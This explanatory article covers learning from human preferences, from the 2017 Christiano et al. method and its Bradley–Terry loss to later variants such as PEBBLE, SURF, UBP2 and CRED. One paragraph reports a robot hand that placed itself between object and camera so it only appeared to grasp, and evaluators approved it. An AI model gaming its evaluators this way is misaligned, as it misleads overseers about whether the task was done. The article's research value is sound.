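# Contrastive and few-shot variants of learning from preferences

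## What did the original method ask of people?

Learning from preferences trains a computer system on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. A person compares two short recordings of what the system does, or two texts it has produced, and picks the better one. The training procedure uses many such choices to estimate what people want, then trains the system to do more of it. The approach suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Researchers have applied it to simulated robots, video games, image generation and large language models.

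*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied learning from preferences to deep neural networks. Its method needed people to make several hundred to several thousand choices for every task, and researchers have since developed many variants. Contrastive variants train directly on pairs of better and worse examples. Few-shot variants first train on many earlier tasks or people, then adapt to a new one from a few choices. How much human effort either kind saves depends on how the 2017 method used each choice and why it needed so many.

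The method belongs to reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent (a program that controls, say, a simulated robot) observes the state of its environment, takes an action and arrives in a new state. At each step it also receives a number, the reward, which is high when things go well. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, a short stretch of a trajectory is a segment, and the rewards along either one add up to its return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the agent's aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

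$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $R$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Someone has to write $R$, and what the agent learns depends on it. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that people can hardly steer a body with many joints and a non-human shape. A person also can't replace $R$ by scoring every step, because deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds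 or thousands of hours of experience. Choosing between two clips is less demanding because the person only has to judge, and only occasionally.

Smaller versions of this idea existed before 2017. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the agent show one whole trajectory at a time, and the judge ranked it against the best one so far. They tried this on two small problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, the agent matched a method that had started from an expert's demonstration, though a program stood in for the human judge. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) instead asked for comparisons between pairs of short snippets that begin in the same state, again with an automated expert. Both methods learned few parameters.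 Akrour and colleagues fitted one weight per cluster of sensor readings, and the policies of Wilson and colleagues had between 12 and 100 parameters.

Christiano and colleagues combined the loop from Akrour's group with the short clips from the other group, and replaced the small models with deep networks. They estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time, because a clip is much quicker to judge than a whole trajectory.

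### The loop

The method maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, which gives a score to each step of behaviour. Three processes update them side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts. The agent never sees the true reward.
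2. A program picks pairs of segments from these trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program throws the pair away.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far, and the updated reward model goes back into step 1.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps training with the current reward model while the person reviews the next clips.

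Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs by training three reward models, each on its own random resample of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. The first comparisons, a quarter of the total for the robots and 500 for each Atari game, showed behaviour from an untrained policy, which moves at random. After that, they asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

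The instructions told contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. The instructions also stated the goal of each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the centre of the body should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Atari, contractors first played the game for five minutes. So on these benchmark tasks people were mostly applying a written criterion, which makes it easier for them to agree than if the goal were unstated.

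### From answers to rewards

A choice between clips is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the chance of a person preferring segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ depends on the sum of the rewards inside each:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

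Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's estimate for one step. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives the logistic function of a difference, $1/(1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)})$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two sums. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Each sum is its clip's partial return. Using it assumes that people ignore what might come before or after the clip, but they might instead judge the clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play.

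The training objective is the cross-entropy loss between these predictions and the answers,

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \mu(1) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1],$$

with the minus sign applying to both terms. The label $\mu$ puts all its weight on the clip that the person preferred, or half on each after a tie.

The reward model might currently give the rewards (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) to two clips of three steps. The sums are 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the clip with the higher sum is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If the person does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the person chooses the other clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$. Training lowers the loss by raising the predicted rewards in the clip the person chose and lowering those in the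 other, with larger changes when the choice went against the prediction.

Adding 5 to the reward at every step changes the clips to (6, 5, 6) and (5, 6, 5). Their sums are now 17 and 16, so the difference is still 1, and the probability and loss don't change. The same holds for any constant, as long as the clips are equally long. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the rewards, however many are collected, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the reward model's output to an average of zero.

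A constant added to the reward matters once the agent can end an episode early, because a positive constant encourages the agent to stay alive and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from all their tasks, but they did so because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals something about the goal that no person supplied.

The researchers also adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. In the example, this lowers the predicted probability from 0.731 to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708$. The correction matters more for lopsided pairs, where it caps the loss from a single mistaken label at $-\ln 0.05$, about 3.0. Under the plain formula, one mistake could produce a loss of any size and change the reward model a lot.

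### How many answers, and how much time

The table gives the number of human answers that Christiano and colleagues used.

| Task | Answers from people | Who answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Contractors; for two tasks, a researcher | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Mixed, from failure on Qbert to better than the true reward on Enduro |
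| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | Researchers | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah running on one leg | 800 | Researchers | Moves forward on one leg |
| Enduro, keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | Researchers | Stays level for much of the episode |

People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, and each experiment with human answers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a scripted teacher, a program that answers from the task's true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful. The exception was the Ant robot, where human answers were more useful because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help. With 1,400 scripted answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true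 reward. The researchers suggest that this is because the learned reward gives credit earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to success.

Atari was harder. Training on 5,500 human answers often worked only about as well as training on 40% fewer answers (3,300) from a program. Christiano and colleagues suspect this was due to labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow range of play. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game score with the same family of algorithm. Every result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between the human and program results mean little.

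The backflip is the method's best example because no reward function for it existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training the backflip took less than an hour of human effort and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which gave a less elegant flip. People compared 900 pairs of clips, each clip a second and a half long. That comes to 45 minutes of video, roughly a hundredth of what the agent did. For the work as a whole, the conference abstract of Christiano and colleagues gives a smaller share, about 0.1% of the agent's interactions.

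Needing only a few answers from people does not help if those answers are wrong. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators approved this behavior, so the team had to add visual cues to the scene to help people judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of answers further already brought diminishing returns. They estimated that 5,000 Atari answers cost about 36 dollars in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing. That comparison holds for one task in an inexpensive simulator. The labour cost recurs with every new task, and with every new person if the system has to fit individuals. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, consider thousands of answers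 far too many for real people even on a single task.

### Clips against frames, and questions at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used the scripted teacher for these tests, with 700 answers per robotics task and about 5,500 per Atari game.

On the robotics tasks, the researchers tried shortening the clips to a single step. Performance fell by a large margin, and they estimate that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. The scripted teacher takes almost no time to read a clip, so the researchers chose the length by watching people. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, but for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to the length.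 The researchers picked about the shortest length at which that proportion held, which was one to two seconds.

Another test put all the questions at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part led the agent to behave strangely. On Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. Kaufmann and colleagues cite later support from a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which a policy got worse when it was optimized too hard against a reward model that no longer received new answers. But they also cite McKinney and colleagues (2022), who found that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. Answers are thus partly tied to the policy whose behaviour people were judging, which limits their reuse.

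Choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on some tasks and worse on others. When the researchers fitted the reward model to exact scores for each clip instead of comparisons, it did much worse on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot. On Atari, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better.

### Why it took so many answers

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. Palan and colleagues describe the difficulty as learning a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary feedback, and note that a comparison gives the learner much less information than a demonstration. In the ideal case that Akrour and colleagues describe, however, each question halves the remaining hypotheses, so 20 questions would identify one candidate among a million.

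Answers to real questions carry well under one bit of information. If the reward model already predicts an answer with probability 0.731, the answer can carry at most 0.84 bits, and some of that is noise in the person's choice. Many questions also compare two almost identical behaviours. This is largely why, in the car-on-a-hill problem of Wilson and colleagues, more than 500 random questions did only as well as 50 chosen ones.

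An answer also doesn't show which moment in the clip decided it. In the worked example, the loss pushes up the predicted rewards of all three steps in the preferred clip equally, including the middle step, which may have contributed nothing. The robotics clips were 15 to 60 steps long, and the reward model can learn to distinguish the good steps from the idle ones only when they appear again in other clips with other answers.

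The reward model was also trained from scratch. Akrour and Wilson had small models to fit. Christiano and colleagues' robotics reward model had two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and their Atari model took in four images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time. Such a network has to learn from the answers which features of the images matter before it can learn which of them people like, and it has to start over for the next task. Hejna and Sadigh attribute much of the need for so many answers to training on each task separately. They count thousands to tens of thousands of scripted answers per task in deep methods, including the later PEBBLE, and argue that learning to open windows and drawers should make it easier to learn to open a door.

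Finally, the behaviour that people judge keeps changing. The first 175 of the 700 robotics answers concerned a robot that moved at random. These answers teach the reward model that falling over is bad, but not which of two good strides is better, because no clip yet shows a stride. As the policy improves, it reaches states that no one has judged, so people have to judge those too. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, the earliest 2,500 were no longer used.

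### What a variant can trade for human answers

A method that requires less from people usually needs another source of information. Five kinds of data are involved, and the 2017 method used very different amounts of each.

- Human answers are the scarce item, at 700 to 5,500 per task in the main experiments. They also differ in quality, as the gap between contractors and the scripted teacher on Atari shows.
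- Unlabelled behaviour is a record of states and actions that nobody has judged. The 2017 agent produced a great deal of it and used it to train the policy, but the reward model learned only from the clips that people had compared.
- Interaction with the environment is fresh trial and error, which yields new behaviour for people to judge. It is cheap in a simulator, where an Atari run took 50 million steps, and slow or dangerous on a physical robot.
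- Data from other tasks or other people may include old comparisons, or recordings with known rewards from which a program can generate comparisons. The 2017 method used none.
- Pretrained models are networks that have already learned from large general collections of text or images. The 2017 method used none of these either. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a language model that learns to complete a sentence about a man who was angry because his vacuum robot broke a vase. It has picked up, before anyone compares a single pair of clips, that people would rather keep their vases whole.

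## How can one task be learned from fewer comparisons?

A method can learn a single task from fewer comparisons by making more use of behaviour that nobody has judged, choosing pairs more carefully, or having the agent produce better pairs. Hejna and Sadigh also use comparisons from earlier tasks, whereas the methods below start each task from scratch. These methods still use a reward model and ask people to choose between two behaviours, but they make up for fewer answers with more simulation, more computation or stronger assumptions about what people want.

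### PEBBLE: explore first and reuse old experience

The 2017 method spent its first questions on random movement, and two clips of random twitching look so alike that people find them hard to judge. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any human input. It earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and the program stores every step in a replay buffer, which is a record of all past experience.
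2. A person compares pairs of clips, and supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers with the same Bradley–Terry loss as before.
3. The updated reward model recalculates the reward of every step in the replay buffer.
4. The policy trains on old and new steps together and adds fresh behaviour to the buffer. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

The exploration reward for a state $s$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

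where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. A state that is far from everything the agent has visited earns more than one in a crowded region. By the time the questions start, the agent moves in more varied and coherent ways, so the clips differ visibly.

Step 4 needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from any stored time step. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy does and then discard that data. PEBBLE instead uses soft actor-critic, which is off-policy. It trains a Q-function to estimate the return that will follow a given action in a given state, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Lee and colleagues argue that off-policy learning saves human effort as well as simulation, because an agent that learns slowly needs supervision for longer.

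However, old experience in the buffer still has its old rewards. Suppose the reward model gave a step a reward of 0.8 early in training, but gives the same step −0.2 after another hundred answers. Without the relabelling in step 3, the Q-function would keep learning from the 0.8. Relabelling the buffer requires only computation.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on three simulated locomotion tasks, Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, with ten runs each. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and even with 2,100 answers it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. They compared each method with the same algorithm trained on the true reward, so the result doesn't merely show that soft actor-critic is stronger than PPO. PEBBLE also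 matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated manipulation tasks.

The evidence for a saving is the side-by-side comparison, because 1,400 is not low in itself: the 2017 method did as well with that number on its own tasks.

On Quadruped-walk with 1,400 answers, adding relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on Quadruped and Walker, which suggests it is useful with other algorithms too.

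The trials with people used far fewer answers. Lee and colleagues compared one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with 50. They also used 200 answers to teach the Walker to walk on both legs. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had reached the maximum score by walking on one leg.

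The backflip had taken 900 answers in 2017, 18 times as many as Lee and colleagues used, but this ratio is weak evidence that the newer method needs fewer. Lee and colleagues knew the method well. They showed the new behaviours in videos and still frames but did not score them, and they did not teach the same behaviours with the older method.

### SURF: the model's own guesses as labels

PEBBLE's policy learns from the whole buffer, but its reward model learns only from the clips that people have compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also trains the reward model on the rest of the buffer, using semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

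At each round of questions, the program draws ten times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones from the buffer. The reward model predicts which clip a person would prefer, and if it is confident enough, the program treats the prediction as an answer. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{person}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{guess}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{P} > \tau],$$

where both losses are the cross-entropy from before, $\lambda$ is 1, and the last factor is 1 when the predicted probability $\hat{P}$ of the guessed answer exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a prediction of 0.99 means that the predicted rewards of the two clips differ by 4.6 in total.

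SURF also crops the clips, which turns each human answer into many slightly different training examples. From two clips of 50 steps, it might keep steps 3 to 47 of one and steps 6 to 50 of the other, and assume that the preference stays the same. The two cropped clips must be equally long because the model compares sums of rewards.

Cropping also makes the guesses more useful. A guess made with 99% confidence from the full clips has a loss of only 0.01 on those clips, so training on them would barely change the reward model. The program instead computes the loss on the cropped clips. If the model gives the same preference a probability of only 0.7 after cropping, the loss is 0.36, and training brings the two predictions closer together.

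With a few hundred scripted answers, SURF reached a success rate of about 100% on a complex robot-arm task, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE. Park and colleagues ran each method five times. The scripted teacher made no mistakes, so SURF's first guesses were based on correct labels.

SURF needs more computation and relies on two assumptions. The first is that no short moment decides the answer, so a clip can be cropped safely. This fails if a robot falls over on the last step of a clip and the program cuts that step. The second is that a confident reward model is usually right. If it is confidently wrong, training on its guesses reinforces the error. The threshold guards against this, and Park and colleagues used the stricter value for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah. On a new task without a true reward, someone would have to choose the threshold with no score to check it against.

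### Meta-Reward-Net: judging the reward by what it teaches

A reward model can predict people's answers well and still train the policy poorly. Meta-Reward-Net (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with two nested levels of training. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning the reward function from how well the Q-function performs. The inner level trains the Q-function on the current reward model, and the outer level adjusts the reward model according to the result. The method needs no new kind of data, but the outer level takes more computation.

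Nabail and colleagues ran Meta-Reward-Net on ten Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher. Its success rate, averaged over all of training and all ten tasks, was 61.6%. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 94.2% on closing a door, with at most 500 answers, to 7.5% on hammering a nail, with at most 10,000. Their comparison didn't include PEBBLE or SURF, so these figures don't show how many answers the second level saves over either method.

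### Which pairs are worth asking about?

The methods so far extract more information from each answer, while active query selection is meant to produce better questions. The program scores many candidate pairs and shows people only those with the highest scores.

Selection by disagreement, the rule from 2017, picks the pairs on which several reward models, called an ensemble, differ most. Selection by entropy picks the pairs whose predicted answer is most uncertain. For a predicted probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

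$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p),$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The two rules can rank pairs quite differently, as the table shows for an ensemble of three models.

| Predictions of the three models | Average | Standard deviation (disagreement) | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 bit | 0.35 bits |
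| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 bits | 0 |

In the top row, the models predict different preferences, so the person's answer will show which model is closer. In the middle row, all three models give each clip a 0.5 chance of being preferred, perhaps because the clips are equally good, so neither answer would favor one model over the others. Entropy is the same for both pairs because the predictions average 0.5 in each.

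Information gain, in the last column, separates the two sources of uncertainty. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The top row gives $1 - (0.47 + 1 + 0.47)/3 = 0.35$ bits, and the middle row gives $1 - 1 = 0$.

As in 2017, choosing which pairs to compare has had mixed results. In PEBBLE, both disagreement and entropy beat random choice on Quadruped-walk, but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared the selection rules across five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five.

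One possible reason is that the models in an ensemble are too similar. If they agree even where the answers collected so far leave room for doubt, their disagreement doesn't reliably show which questions to ask. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) trained a group of agents, each on its own reward model from an ensemble. In a simple navigation task, the reward models became similar and the agents took largely overlapping paths. In their tests, the group performed much like QPA, a method that doesn't model uncertainty about the reward and picks its questions at random from the current policy's behaviour.

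Another approach is to choose a whole batch of pairs at once, so that several people can answer at the same time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) does this with optimal experimental design, a statistical technique for choosing the most informative measurements. The paper proves performance guarantees for its algorithms and reports that, with a small number of questions, their results are competitive with training on a known reward.

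### PreferenceEKF: many reward models without training many

Calculating information gain requires a range of plausible reward models, and training each one separately takes a lot of compute. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, instead keeps a probability distribution over reward models and samples as many as needed.

A distribution over all the weights of a network would be far too large. Even for the 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers of a small reward model, a table of how each weight varies with every other would have almost 17 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore restrict the distribution to a subspace, a small set of directions in which the weights may move together:

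$$\theta = A z + \theta_*.$$

Here $\theta_*$ holds the weights after brief training on a small starting set of answers, $z$ is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix $A$ converts $z$ into changes to all the weights. The method records how the weights move during the brief training and uses the 200 main directions of movement as the columns of $A$. The covariance matrix now has 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries.

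Each new answer updates the distribution over $z$ through an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm often used to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here it tracks the person's reward function, and each answer is a measurement. Each update needs only the latest answer, whereas the ensemble retrains on all the answers so far. The program then draws 100 reward models and computes the information gain of candidate pairs to choose the next question.

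Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 tasks with recorded behaviour, using 60 simulated answers per task in addition to the starting set. PreferenceEKF predicted unseen answers as well as or better than the four alternatives, and it trained about five times faster than an ensemble of five models. But policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly whichever active method was used, and they did about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

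The method uses less computation than an ensemble, but it needs a pool of recorded behaviour to choose from. It can often do without the starting set of answers, because choosing the 200 directions at random works well enough. It also assumes that one set of preferences explains the answers, because its distribution has a single peak. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many crowd workers, neither PreferenceEKF nor the alternatives predicted them well.

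### Producing behaviour that is worth comparing

A selection rule can only choose among behaviours that the agent has already shown. If the agent has settled into one way of walking, even the best pair of clips will show two similar walks. Recent methods therefore change what the agent does while it collects clips.

PB² trains several policies at once on a shared reward model. One reference policy only maximises the learned reward. Each of the others maximises

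$$\hat{r}(s, a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s),$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ comes from a discriminator, a network that guesses from a state $s$ which policy $i$ produced it. If the discriminator is 90% sure that a state belongs to a policy, the logarithm is −0.11. At 25% it is −1.39. Each policy therefore earns more by going where the others don't. If a policy's predicted return drops below a set fraction of the reference policy's, it loses this bonus until it catches up, which keeps the group from exploring behaviour that people have already rejected.

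People then compare clips from different policies, which are easier to tell apart. In the version for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, Driss and colleagues report that existing methods can get stuck on mediocre behaviour and need excessive feedback, while PB² explores preferences more effectively and works much better when a simulated teacher makes mistakes on similar clips. Programs, not people, gave all the answers in their experiments. A drawback is that PB² has to train several policies and a discriminator for a single task.

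UBP2, the method that Nabail and colleagues propose, sends one agent towards what it doesn't yet know. It learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to imagine the outcome of possible plans. It gives each imagined plan a score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left(\mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d\right) + \gamma^H \left(\mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q\right).$$

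The terms $\mu_r$ and $\mu_q$ are the predicted reward at a step and the predicted return after the plan ends. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that later return, and the $\lambda$ factors set how much each counts. A plan scores well if its predicted reward and return are high or if its outcome is uncertain. The agent carries out only the first action of the best plan, then plans again. Once the answers run out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

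On the ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over training. The same planner without the uncertainty terms or UBP2's method of choosing questions averaged 62.6%, and RUNE, which adds a bonus for reward uncertainty but doesn't plan, averaged 60.8%. Every method had the same limit on simulated answers, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 depending on the task. An average over training is higher when an agent succeeds early, so the gap mainly shows faster learning from the same number of answers. UBP2 also performed well with smaller limits, but this was tested on only two tasks.

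Without uncertainty about the reward, UBP2 averaged 75.5%, barely different from the full method. Without uncertainty about the dynamics, its average fell to 69.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from learning how the world works, which has little to do with people's preferences.

Without its method for choosing questions, UBP2's average fell to 69.3%. The method scores each pair of clips by adding the ensemble's average predicted probability that one particular clip wins to the standard deviation of those predictions. On some hard tasks, this rule beat both disagreement and entropy. Entropy averaged 0.1% success on opening a door. It is unclear why the rule works. In the table above, it would score the disputed pair in the top row at 0.83 and the predictable pair in the bottom row at 0.95, so it would choose the pair whose comparison would reveal almost nothing.

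UBP2 replaces some trial and error with heavy computation. Before every real action, the planner runs six rounds, each evaluating 512 imagined action sequences of 7 or 11 steps. UBP2 also depends on a good dynamics model. When the agent learned Cheetah-run from images, a method without planning did better.

### CRED: six questions and a short list of features

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the scene as well as the behaviour. A delivery robot can't find out whether a customer minds it crossing grass if no route on the current map crosses grass. CRED can turn a stretch of gravel into grass in simulation and then ask the customer about it.

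The method assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of known features,

$$R(\xi) = w^\top \Phi(\xi),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ might list the length of a route and the distance it covers on each surface, and $w$ holds the weights that the person gives them. CRED keeps a probability distribution over $w$ and searches for each question on two levels:

1. An outer search proposes a scene, such as a new arrangement of objects on a table.
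2. An inner search draws very different candidates for $w$ from the distribution and works out the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.
3. The outer search uses that gain to propose a better scene. After a set number of rounds, the person sees the best pair found.

One candidate for $w$ might penalise grass heavily and another hardly at all. The best routes under the two candidates will differ in how much grass they cross, so the person's choice between the routes shows which candidate is closer to that person's preferences.

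In a study by Tung and colleagues, 25 participants each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The tasks were carrying a cup over a cluttered table and delivering food through streets. The study measured the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, where 1 is perfect. In the table task, the median was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in randomly altered scenes, and 0.51 for a method modelled on the 2017 one. In the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random scenes in the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer and less mentally demanding.

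This is stronger evidence about people than PEBBLE's trials, because the participants were not the researchers and each tried all three methods. But Tung and colleagues told them what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that there was a correct answer to measure against. The study therefore tested how well six answers convey a preference that participants were given and didn't have to work out themselves.

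Six answers can be enough largely because someone has listed the relevant features in advance, so only their weights must be learned. The table task had four weights and the delivery task five, whereas the 2017 reward model had thousands. If a person cares about something that isn't on the list, such as the noise the robot makes, no number of questions will reveal it. CRED also needs a simulator in which it can rearrange the scene, and it must plan many trajectories in many candidate scenes before it can generate a question.

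## Can richer answers or machine answers replace many human comparisons?

Even with CRED's carefully chosen questions, each answer is a choice between two behaviours and carries at most one bit. A person can give more information per answer by ranking several clips, grading them or demonstrating the task, but each answer then takes more effort. Alternatively, a pretrained model can answer in the person's place, though a person must still describe the goal and check the outcome.

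### Rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all the clips, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $S_{(k)}$ is the sum of predicted rewards in the clip that the person put in place $k$, the probability of the whole ranking of $K$ clips is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp S_{(k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp S_{(j)}}.$$

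Suppose three clips have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first clip is chosen first with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1) = 0.665$, and the second is then chosen over the third with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. The probability of ranking them first, second, third is therefore $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$. With two clips, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

A ranking of four clips gives the order of six pairs, but it carries less information than six independent comparisons. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 24 = 4.58$ bits. If the person puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so that pair adds no information.

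Ranking four clips may take a person about as much thought as answering five well-chosen questions, because sorting four items by comparing two at a time can take five comparisons. The ranking saves viewing time, since the person watches four clips instead of the ten shown in five separate questions, but they have to keep all four in mind.

A training procedure can use the Plackett–Luce formula directly, or it can split each ranking into its pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair. OpenAI split the rankings for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model for which people ranked several responses to the same prompt. Splitting treats the pairs as independent, so it gives some probability to circular answers that no ranking can contain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the example with three clips, circular answers get 13% of the probability.

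### What the theory guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed how fast such a reward estimate improves. They assume, as CRED does, that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that best fit $n$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

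$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The subscript $\Sigma$ means that errors are weighted by how much the compared items differed in the relevant features. The constant $C$ grows with the range of possible rewards. Halving the error bound takes four times as many answers, and doubling the number of features takes roughly twice as many to keep the same bound. This fits with CRED's success on tasks with four or five weights. The bound doesn't apply directly to the 2017 reward model, which also had to learn its features.

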